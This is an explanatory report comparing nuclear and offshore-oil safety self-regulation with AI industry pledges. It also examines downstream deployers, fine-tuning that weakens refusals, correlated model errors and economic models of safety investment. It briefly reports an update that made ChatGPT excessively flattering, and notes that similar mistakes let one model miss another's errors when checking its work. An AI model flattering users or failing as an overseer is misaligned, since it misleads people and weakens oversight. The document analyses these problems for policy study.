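The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants. Every two years, a team of about 20 people examines each plant. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest are staff from other utilities who come for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watch operators handle simulated emergencies, and then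 write a report. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president takes the chief executives of all the utilities into a private room and tells them every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A plant that gets a 5 shuts down, and INPO last gave that grade in the late 1980s. At dinner, INPO congratulates the plants with a 1 in front of everyone, an honour that one former executive compared to an Academy Award.

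The utilities' shared insurer can also see the grades, and it charges the best plants less. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) notes that a utility suspended from membership would have trouble getting insurance, though INPO had never had to suspend one by then.

INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant. From 1984 INPO's inspectors found serious problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where workers were sleeping on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, whose concerns led the commission to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a restart plan, an INPO panel condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. King and Lenox call the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase from Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard study of INPO.

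By INPO's figures, the typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and by 2007 most had none. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate fell to about a seventh of their former levels. INPO can't be credited with all of this improvement, because the regulator was changing its own rules over the same years. Every utility also joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Statistical evidence for the strongest programmes may always be limited for this reason.

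Nuclear operators also had a stronger financial reason to prioritise safety than companies in most industries. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive cited in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). But the system has missed problems. In 2002, more than twenty years after inspections began, INPO had to warn its members about the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the lid of the reactor vessel had deteriorated and the safety culture had slipped.

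New firms have been slow to join the system. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others said it was "too early" to commit. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission plans to cut its inspections, partly on the grounds that the industry's safety culture is strong. If the agency relies on INPO while new firms stay outside it, some reactors could get less scrutiny from both.

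### What the oil industry copied

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the worst offshore oil spill in American history. The national commission recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote the industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost any operator could reach.

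The American Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety. The Center adopted the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' practice of sharing lessons between companies, and it accredits the outside firms that audit operators' safety systems. According to Offshore magazine's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*, it was at one point the only body the regulator had approved to accredit them.

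The Center for Offshore Safety was not independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called for an offshore safety organisation with "no advocacy role". According to WorkBoat's *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further*, the Center could become that organisation if it left API and every company in the industry had to join. The Center's director responded that it had already carried out several of the recommendations and would "love for everybody to be a member", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016). Six years later, its members accounted for about 75% of the hours worked offshore, according to World Oil (2022). The Center also issues certificates rather than grades like those INPO gives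 nuclear plants, so a company that barely qualifies isn't shamed by its result.

The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) found that offshore work in the Gulf has become safer since 2010. The government made several of the improvements that Safety+Health lists from the report, including creating a new regulator and requiring safety-management systems. The National Academies found "little evidence" that companies were working together on safety culture, as INPO was supposed to inspire them to do.

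An older comparison also suggests that regulators strongly affect safety. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate of offshore workers per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. *Changing Business as Usual* attributes the gap to differences in culture and regulation. European regulators had required a full safety-management system for years, while the American Petroleum Institute (API) had lobbied against such a requirement in the United States.

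### The AI industry's pledges in late 2026

King later said in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes tend to have an outside force that can discipline members, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. The nuclear case adds to this list a reputation that members cannot avoid sharing, and the oil case adds independence from the lobbyists.

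AI developers share a reputation to some extent. Six companies signed the Accord, although the hacking reports that preceded it concerned only two. But an AI developer that loses the public's trust may also lose customers to its competitors. Nuclear utilities gained little from each other's disgrace because regulation shielded them from much of the competition that other firms face. AI developers therefore have less reason to help each other than the utility executives who lent each other their best engineers.

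The AI industry's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founders asked it to support safety research, identify good practice and share information with governments and others, but gave it no power to inspect or punish members. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models and threats to them. The chemical industry's record suggests that this exchange is the part of the Forum's work most likely to succeed, because a developer that hears about an attack on a rival can protect itself. It is less likely to make developers spend money preventing harm to other people.

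The Accord's provision for an independent auditor goes further than Responsible Care did in its first decade. But without a common test, nobody could compare developers' results and announce grades. The later history of Responsible Care suggests that an audit confirming that a developer has followed its own procedures may not change the developer's behaviour.

Sanctions are the weakest point. The Accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores its controls. Some companies promised safety frameworks around the time of the Seoul summit and failed to publish them. They still kept whatever goodwill the promise had earned them, which is a small example of the adverse-selection problem.

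The federal government has the power to back up a voluntary programme, but it isn't clear what would prompt it to act. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that it could get a model withdrawn. But that order concerned who could use the models, and the Accord creates no channel like the one through which INPO reports a failing plant. The state laws provide some of the missing enforcement and, unlike a voluntary programme, also apply to companies that sign nothing.

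The Forum's independence is harder to judge. It is separate from any general lobbying group, which makes it more independent than the Center for Offshore Safety. But its members fund it, and they also lobby governments on AI law themselves. INPO's members fund it too, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned its impartiality for that reason. But INPO stays out of legislative campaigns because it believes they would damage its credibility.

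### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference between nuclear power and AI is speed. INPO inspects fixed sites that use a small number of well-known designs, so a visit every two years is frequent enough. AI companies release models so quickly that inspectors on that schedule would miss whole generations. They would have to examine how a company works, not just one model, and return whenever its methods changed. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, raised a similar point about oil, where companies keep moving to new places with new technology. The commission accepted that an oil version would have to differ from INPO, but still recommended one. Frequent releases could even help, because inspectors could check a company at each launch, and a company that failed would lose weeks of sales, whereas a nuclear operator could lose the use of a power station.

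AI developers should be easier to organise because there are few of them. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that large groups need penalties to stop members from freeloading, while in a small group one or two members may care enough about the result to bear most of the cost. Six companies signed the Accord, compared with 26 nuclear utilities and well over a hundred chemical firms. But expulsion is awkward with so few members, since removing one would leave much of the industry outside the rules. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another. The six signatories aren't the whole industry either, as Microsoft stayed out and no Chinese developer signed.

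Perhaps the biggest difference between AI and nuclear power is that much of the danger from AI comes from people who are trying to cause harm. If a developer explains how somebody got past its safeguards, the next attacker can use the explanation, whereas INPO can circulate a lesson about a faulty valve without making any valve less safe. Developers therefore have more reason than utilities to keep such information secret, but also more reason to warn one another, since a trick that works on one model may well work on the rest. INPO combined secrecy with warnings by keeping its grades from the public while letting the insurer see them and alerting the regulator to serious problems. An AI body could do the same, but outsiders would have to trust it without seeing the results, and INPO needed most of a decade and the Peach Bottom affair to earn that kind of trust.

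Measurement may be the biggest obstacle to knowing whether the pledges work. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made every sizeable factory report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. They thought that in many industries such a study "would be almost impossible". AI's closest equivalent to an emissions register is the incident reports that state laws are beginning to require. These cover only serious incidents at a few large developers, so a researcher comparing the Accord's signatories with Microsoft would have very little data.

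## What does a company inherit from the model it builds on?

Most organisations that use AI have no part in safety frameworks or accords. They inherit the developers' safety work through the product, along with whatever the developers missed.

Suppose a software firm builds a customer-service chatbot for a bank. When a customer types a question, the firm's software adds its own instructions, such as "answer only questions about accounts", and sends everything to the AI developer's servers through an internet connection called an API. A filter may check the text before it reaches the model, and another may check the model's answer before it goes back to the bank's website. The firm never holds a copy of the model and can't examine its workings.

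### What survives each kind of use

A company that builds on a model inherits its trained behaviour, which is part of the model's weights. This includes what the model refuses to do, when it adds a warning and how readily it agrees with the user. It also includes faults, such as the sentences Whisper invents in its transcripts. Updates can bring changes customers never asked for, as in 2025, when one made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

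Filters are separate programs that don't come with the weights, so a firm that downloads a model has to install its own. Default settings, such as whether a person must approve an action before the software takes it, last only until somebody changes them. Documentation describes the model as its developer tested it, so it goes out of date when another firm retrains the model.

| | Used over the internet | Fine-tuned on the developer's servers | Weights downloaded |
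|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Kept | Often weaker | Kept until somebody retrains the model |
| Developer's filters | Kept | Usually kept | Lost |
| Default settings | Kept until changed | Kept until changed | Only those supplied with the files |
| Documentation | Applies | Describes the model before the change | Applies until somebody retrains the model |
| Faults | Kept until the developer repairs them | Kept, perhaps with new ones | Kept, and repairs don't reach old copies |

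Downloading a model also has safety advantages. A hospital can run it on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building. But Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* warns that developers effectively can't shut down systems that others build on openly released weights. It advises developers to build in safety features that are hard to remove, which is difficult when anyone can retrain the model.

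### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

A firm can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) retrained two small models on questions and answers with no harmful content. In every case, the retrained model complied with more harmful requests than the original. The researchers think most well-meaning developers don't know this happens. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews one explanation, that safety training changes a model only superficially, so later training easily disturbs it.

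Specialised training doesn't reliably make a model safer in its own field. Two papers tested medical versions of general models, and neither found a dependable benefit. Their results for UltraMedical differ. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a consistent improvement in safety, while *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found one UltraMedical model far less safe than the model it came from. The papers used different tasks, so both results may be right. A hospital therefore can't tell from the word "medical" whether a model is safe for its purpose.

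One safety test of the finished product isn't enough, because a firm may get a good score by chance. Fraser and colleagues got noticeably different safety scores from models trained on the same data with the same settings, and even from repeated tests of a single model.

### Do downstream developers check?

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 downstream developers for about an hour each and surveyed 86 others online. They also sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI.

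Most interviewees knew the main dangers, and 13 of the 18 raised harmful, biased or inappropriate output. Fourteen described testing their product's safety, although for some this meant trying a few questions and reading the answers. Far fewer described investigating a model before choosing it. Five looked up safety information about the model, such as how robust it was, and three examined the data behind it. Eight relied on the model's supplier to have followed good safety practice.

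The survey's respondents rated how strongly they agreed that various obstacles made safety work harder. Poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied for the highest score, 4.26 out of 5. Of the practices in the survey, respondents were least likely to collect users' reports of safety problems, and about one in eight never did.

Unreliable models contributed to 50.3% of the incidents, and harmful or biased output to 32.4%. Careless or unintended use, such as laying off employees on a system's advice without human review, was involved in 30.9%. These shares overlap because one incident can have several causes. Survey respondents had rated careless use the least important of eight concerns, though all eight scored between 4.21 and 4.56 out of 5.

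The incidents aren't a record of what the interviewees' own products did, and some, such as self-driving cars running red lights, have little to do with frontier developers. Interviewees may also have done things they didn't mention. But only 13 of the 667 people Gao and colleagues contacted through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, gave an interview. People who volunteer an hour to discuss safety probably care about it more than most, so ordinary practice may well be worse.

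### How much safety information reaches them

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check on the complaint about documentation. It scored 13 AI developers on 100 items of public information. Of these, 36 concern what happens after release, including guidance on responsible use and protections against attack for firms that build on the model. The average developer scored 17.8 out of 36 on these items.

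The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Much of the drop may come from a harder test, because 55 of the items were new and only nine stayed the same. But some developers also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The three highest scorers, led by IBM with 95 points, all sell mainly to businesses. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36.

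OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply most of the models behind AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Apart from those of Chinese developers, nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the agents. Only four agents had their own system card, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

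A model's system card can't fully describe the danger of a product built on it, because that danger depends partly on what a firm connects the model to. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, lets businesses build agents that act on their customer records. It runs on OpenAI's models and chooses among them automatically. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested its security, but doesn't give the methods or results. HubSpot's customers set most of the limits on what their agents may do. Because HubSpot can't foresee every use and its customers can't inspect the model, both depend on precautions they can't fully check.

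Both indexes count only public information. A large bank may get test results under a confidentiality agreement, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to some firms. Only four of the 30 companies gave Staufer and colleagues substantive comments on their entries, so their index may have missed some safeguards. But a small firm choosing a model from the model's website has roughly the information that the indexes found.

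### Who should answer for a modified model?

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) ask whom the law should hold responsible when one company modifies another's model. They write that a modification can raise risk by weakening safeguards or by making the model more capable. For example, a security firm that improves a model's ability to find software flaws may also make it more useful to attackers.

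They cite research in which most of the techniques studied raised a finished model's scores at least as much as training it with five times the computing power would have. Such improvements can be cheap, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But they concede that verified cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace harm to a modification.

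Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, which would let a regulator act against the firm that broke a safeguard. But there are thousands of these firms, and many are small. During 2023, the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models rose from over 1,000 to over 18,000. Compliance costs could drive out start-ups, and a firm that can access a model only over the internet may be unable to find or fix a problem in it.

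Rules could instead require the original developer to plan for what others might do to its model. It could test likely modifications, restrict risky ones and monitor customers for misuse. Original developers are fewer and richer than the companies that build on their models, and many already claim to do some of this. However, a developer liable for its customers' changes might ban modifications altogether, or store customers' conversations for long periods to check for misuse. Most of these controls fail once the weights are public. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbid it to do itself.

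Governments could also rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law instead of passing new rules. This would cost firms less, but courts would act only after somebody had been harmed, and the injured person would have to prove whose carelessness caused the harm.

Williams and colleagues want at least voluntary guidance, and they think any regulation of original developers should cover the risks from modification. They recommend that governments watch for harm before extending duties to downstream firms. If such duties became necessary, they would apply only to firms that modify a model already under regulation. Such a firm would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable if it had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reason to believe it had created an unacceptable risk.

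This is a sensible way to spare small firms, but it depends heavily on what they know. A medical software company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals and never tests for it could escape the duties, even though research on fine-tuning suggests such accidents are common. The proposal partly deals with this by counting an explicit warning from the original developer as a reason to believe a change is dangerous. Developers would then need to publish much clearer warnings than most do now.

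### When everyone inherits the same mistakes

A firm can't find every inherited problem by testing its own product. Some harm appears only when many firms use similar models.

Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to two lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, both reject about 10 of the same people (10% of 10%). If they use the same model in the same way, both reject the same 100. If they use different models but the second lender repeats half of the first lender's mistakes, both reject the same 50.

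Each lender makes 100 mistakes in all three cases, so an auditor who examined only one lender would find no difference. Unrelated mistakes affect more people, 190 rather than 100, but 180 of them can get a loan from the other lender. With a shared model, both lenders reject the same 100 people, so none of them can get a loan.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. Across 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A bank that switches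 to a rival developer's model may therefore still get many of the same errors.

Chance is too low a baseline for judging how often models make the same mistakes, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving exactly together. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

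To see what this could mean for job applicants, Kim and colleagues had 20 models score real CVs, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top-scoring quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, an applicant would have about a 0.3% chance (0.75^20) of getting no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none, though some of them may have been candidates any employer would have rejected.

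In the same simulations, when each employer had one job to fill and all used the same model, the applicants who found work also got jobs they liked better, because the applicants it ranked highest received several offers and could choose among them. Employers hired the best candidates when they used each developer's latest model, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A rule that forced firms to use different models could therefore make hiring worse on average, even if it gave rejected applicants more chances.

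*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The models it studied are old by now, but if the trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes and those mistakes are more alike. This similarity also weakens a common safety measure, in which one model checks another's work, because the checker may miss the same errors.

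### Where should the safety specialists work?

*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a security specialist at a software company, argues against concentrating safety staff at AI developers. It uses the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that safety work ends where the product is made. Whether an agent needs permission to change customer records, for example, depends on the business that uses it. A developer also can't test how a model will treat a hospital's patients without knowing how the hospital will use it.

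The law already puts some of this work on deployers. Under the EU's AI Act, a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan must monitor the system, keep its logs and have competent people oversee it. If the bank substantially modifies the system or puts its own name on it, it takes on the heavier duties of a provider. In 2011, American regulators told banks to manage the risks of the financial models they used and to have informed people challenge the results.

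There is also a good case for keeping specialists at the developers. Only the developer of a closed model has the weights and training records that researchers need to find out why it misbehaves. The developer can also spot an attack that affects many customers, and one repair can protect everyone who uses the model over the internet. Developers can pay for scarce experts, whereas one person whom Gao and colleagues interviewed said their company had no AI safety specialist. Staufer and colleagues point out that heavy reliance on a few models even helps, because evaluators have fewer to examine.

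The essay accepts much of this. It would keep the few dozen people who do fundamental work on securing models and their infrastructure close to the developers, and place most other specialists at the firms that use AI. That division helps with dangers that arise from a particular use, but it helps less with mistakes that many firms share, which no single deployer can detect. It also assumes that deployers will hire people who can test a model. The essay cites a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals in which about 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, but roughly half of the people doing that work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance teams.

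If developers hired more staff, their customers might also do less checking. In the Whisper case, OpenAI was best placed to make the original model invent less text, but only Nabla could decide to keep the recordings.

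## If the developer does more safety work, do its customers do less?

Two recent economic models imply different answers. In the first, a customer does the same amount of safety work however much the developer has done, but a weak rule aimed at the customer can lead the developer to stop doing safety work. In the second, customers cut back one for one as the developer does more, and weak rules do no harm. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about how safety work benefits the firms and when the firms agree on a price.

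### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study one developer and one customer that adapts its model, such as a maker of medical software. The developer moves first and brings the model to a safety level β₀. The customer then raises it to a final level β₁. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue. Their profits are:

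U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀² (developer)

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)² (customer)

Here r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each firm. Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last.

If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally (δ = ½), the customer gets 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. Its marginal cost is twice the amount it has already added, so it stops at 0.25, however much safety the developer added before. The developer faces the same calculation and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

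Now a regulator requires the customer's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the market already delivers, and requires nothing of the developer. If the developer does no safety work, the customer has to do all 0.49 itself. This costs the customer 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it still makes a profit of 0.0049 and stays in business. The developer collects 0.245 at no cost, more than the 0.1875 it earns without the rule. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Without the rule, the developer would lose by doing no safety work, because the customer would stop at 0.25 and the developer's revenue would fall to 0.125.

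A weaker rule can reduce safety by more than 0.01. The developer gains by withdrawing whenever half the required level is more than 0.1875, so whenever the requirement is above 0.375. A floor of 0.38 would therefore cut safety by almost a quarter. Floors below 0.375 change nothing, and floors somewhat above 0.50 raise safety.

These figures hold the revenue split fixed at one half. In the paper's version of the example, the firms renegotiate the split once they know the rule, to maximise their joint profit. The developer's share rises to about 88%, and it supplies 0.245, barely less than before. Final safety is still 0.49, so the rule still backfires, but the developer no longer withdraws completely. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split in which both firms get something, some weak floor on the customer alone will lower safety. The range of harmful floors is wider when the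 developer keeps more of the revenue.

They also simulated almost 50,000 games in which the firms could invest in performance as well as safety, and found the same effect. In some variants where a rule applied only to the customer, the developer spent everything on performance and left safety to the customer.

### Why rules for both firms can help both

Suppose the regulator instead requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product. Each firm now contributes 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives 0.5 in revenue. Safety doubles to 1, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

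Firms can earn more by obeying a rule than by doing as they like, because each pays the whole cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue the work creates, so both stop too early. They could promise each other to do 0.5 each, but the customer moves last and would earn more by breaking its promise. Once the developer has done its part, the customer earns 0.3125 if it does only 0.25 of safety work, compared with 0.25 if it does the promised 0.5. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than if they had made no deal. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" for this reason, and suggest that this may explain why some firms ask for it. A contract with penalties could also hold the customer to its promise, provided the developer could check the customer's work.

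A strict rule for the customer alone, with a floor of 1 on the finished product and none on the developer, would also bring safety to 1. But the developer would do only about 0.29 of the work, just enough to keep the customer from giving up, and the customer would earn nothing. In this example, then, the case for regulating both firms rests partly on avoiding the trap of a weak rule and partly on who pays for a strict one.

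### When customers cut back

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells to several competing customers. The example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The developer first decides how much safety work to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, does its own safety work and competes for sales. Safety work here means collecting examples and training the model on them. Each customer does this much:

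k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

In this formula, k* is the number of examples the customer collects and n is the number the developer collects, counted so that n = 1 means no extra work. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general examples carry over to the customer's particular task. The target k_m is the total at which one more example would cost the customer as much as it saves in accidents. This target rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the cost of examples. The "max" is there because a customer can't collect fewer than zero examples.

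With k_m = 100 and ρ = ½, the developer's work is worth its square root to each customer:

| Developer's examples (n) | Worth to each customer (√n) | Customer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 400 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Customers want a total of 100 and don't care who supplies it. Until the developer reaches 10,000 examples, its extra work only replaces work its customers would have done, so no product gets safer. The customer in Laufer and colleagues' model doesn't cut back like this, because every unit of safety earns it the same amount. In Tsoy's model, each additional example prevents fewer accidents when the AI model is already fairly safe. This assumption is probably closer to how training works, and Tsoy bases it on measured relationships between data and error rates.

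Customers can sometimes cut back without harm. When the developer goes from 1 example to 2,500, it collects 2,499 more and each customer collects 49 fewer. If examples cost everyone the same, this breaks even at 51 customers. With 1,000 customers, the developer's extra examples replace 49,000 of theirs, and the products are just as safe.

The developer may still do too little, because it recovers only part of what it saves its customers. Say it has 100 customers and its fee captures half of each one's saving. Its profit is highest at 625 examples, which are worth 25 to each customer, but the firms' combined profit would be highest at 2,500. The customers would be willing to pay for the additional examples together, but each one negotiates alone. In this case they make up the shortfall themselves, so the shortfall wastes money without lowering safety. With more than 400 customers, the developer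 would do all the safety work, and any shortfall would make every product less safe.

Competition between customers, however, tends to make them do more safety work than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals.

### Why the models disagree about weak rules

In Tsoy's model, a safety floor of 80 on the finished product changes nothing, since customers reach 100 anyway. A floor of 120 makes each customer add 95 examples instead of 75, while the developer still adds 625. The developer has no reason to cut back, because its customers negotiate the fee after they know how much safety work it has done. If it did less, they would have to spend more on safety and would pay less for the model. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on the split before they do the work, so the developer keeps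 its share even if it leaves all the work to the customer.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the other model's simple cost formula and its lack of detail on competition and bargaining. The timing of the price alone may explain it. Suppose that in Laufer and colleagues' example the customer keeps all the revenue and pays the developer a lump sum, negotiated after the developer's work and equal to half of the customer's gain. Without a rule, the developer supplies 0.25 and the customer adds 0.50, so safety is 0.75. Under a floor of 0.70, if the developer did nothing, the customer would have to supply all 0.70, at a cost of 0.49. The gain they share would drop from 0.50 to 0.21, and the developer's half from 0.25 to 0.105. The developer would lose 0.145 to save 0.0625 in costs, so it keeps working and the rule does no harm.

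This protection depends on whether customers can see how much safety work the developer did. A bank that can't tell 625 examples from 2,500 won't pay more for 2,500. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a British forum on AI in finance that regulators help to chair, discussed how firms may have only a limited view of a model's design, changes in its performance and its update schedule. Where that is true, the worry about weak rules deserves more weight than Tsoy's result suggests. System cards and outside test results then also serve an economic purpose, because they let customers reward a careful developer.

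### What this means for regulating both ends

A rule that applies only to developers has different effects in the models. In Laufer and colleagues' example, requiring the developer to contribute 0.5 to safety raises the final level to 0.75, because the customer still adds its usual 0.25. In Tsoy's example, requiring 2,500 examples from the developer lowers the industry's costs but leaves safety at 100. A rule on finished products raises safety more directly, but if it is too strict, firms may stop using the developer's model.

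A regulator that doesn't know which economic model fits has a reasonable argument for setting minimum safety standards for both the developer and the finished product. A standard for the developer prevents the withdrawal that Laufer and colleagues fear, and in Tsoy's model a moderate one can even raise combined profits. A standard for the finished product stops customers from using the developer's extra work as a reason not to improve safety themselves. Setting both also makes practical sense because, as Williams and colleagues note, original developers are unlikely to have the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt an AI model to every field.

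Moving legal liability from customers to the developer might achieve less than it seems to. Tsoy finds that if the law only redistributes existing liability, the developer passes its share on to customers through higher fees, and the amount of safety work stays the same. New liability can increase safety work when accidents are preventable, but it can reduce safety work when most accidents aren't, because it makes the whole business less profitable.

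Neither model can show how much safety society needs, because in both, safety matters only through its effect on the firms' revenue or costs. Tsoy also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

Both main models also have a single developer. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several developers and concludes that competition would lower fees without changing the amount of safety work, as long as switching developers is difficult. The sketch leaves out the pressure to release before a rival, which other game theorists have modelled.

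Perfect enforcement is another strong assumption. The customer facing a floor of 0.49 earns almost nothing by complying. If it could secretly ignore the rule after the developer had withdrawn, it would add only 0.25 and earn 0.0625, nearly 13 times what it earns by complying. Safety would then be half what it was before the rule.

### Do deployers rely on the vendor's tests?

A direct test would compare customers' safety work before and after a developer changed its own. The available surveys mostly record who tests and who buys, so they can show only whether it is plausible that customers rely on the developer. For instance, eight of the 18 people Gao and colleagues interviewed relied on their supplier's safety practice.

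American hospitals provide the most data, though mainly about predictive software, such as programs that estimate which patients will get worse. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) describes a study of 2,425 hospitals led by health researcher Paige Nong. Of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2023, 61% had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those that bought them.

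That pattern fits the idea that buyers leave testing to the vendor. But according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, Nong and colleagues offered another explanation, which is that a hospital needs similar technical skills to build a model and to test one. Hospitals with higher profit margins also tested more, so some of the others may not have been able to afford it.

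Later figures make it less likely that simple reliance on vendors is the full explanation. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year, and the share testing for bias rose from 44% to 57%. About four in five hospitals used models from the vendor of their patient-records software in both years, so testing increased without a move away from vendors. Hospitals that used the market-leading vendor were also more likely to test than the rest, although that may be because they are larger and have more money.

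Local tests can reveal serious problems. Epic, the leading health records vendor, supplied a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* notes that this was far below the advertised performance.

Hospitals are now buying more generative AI, the kind that frontier developers make. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. Of these, 85% got some of it from outside firms other than their records vendor, and only 29% had developed any themselves, compared with 55% for predictive AI. If hospitals that build their own tools do test more, this shift could reduce testing, but the study didn't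 measure that effect.

British finance also depends increasingly on outside suppliers. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), third parties supplied 39% of firms' AI systems but 53% of the most important ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Firms were negotiating for rights to audit their suppliers, which suggests that many don't want to rely on vendors' assurances. But the FCA has seen firms launch automated services for customers without enough testing, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Neither finding shows how common the practice is. The survey's detailed results come from only 105 firms, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), and don't represent the whole sector.

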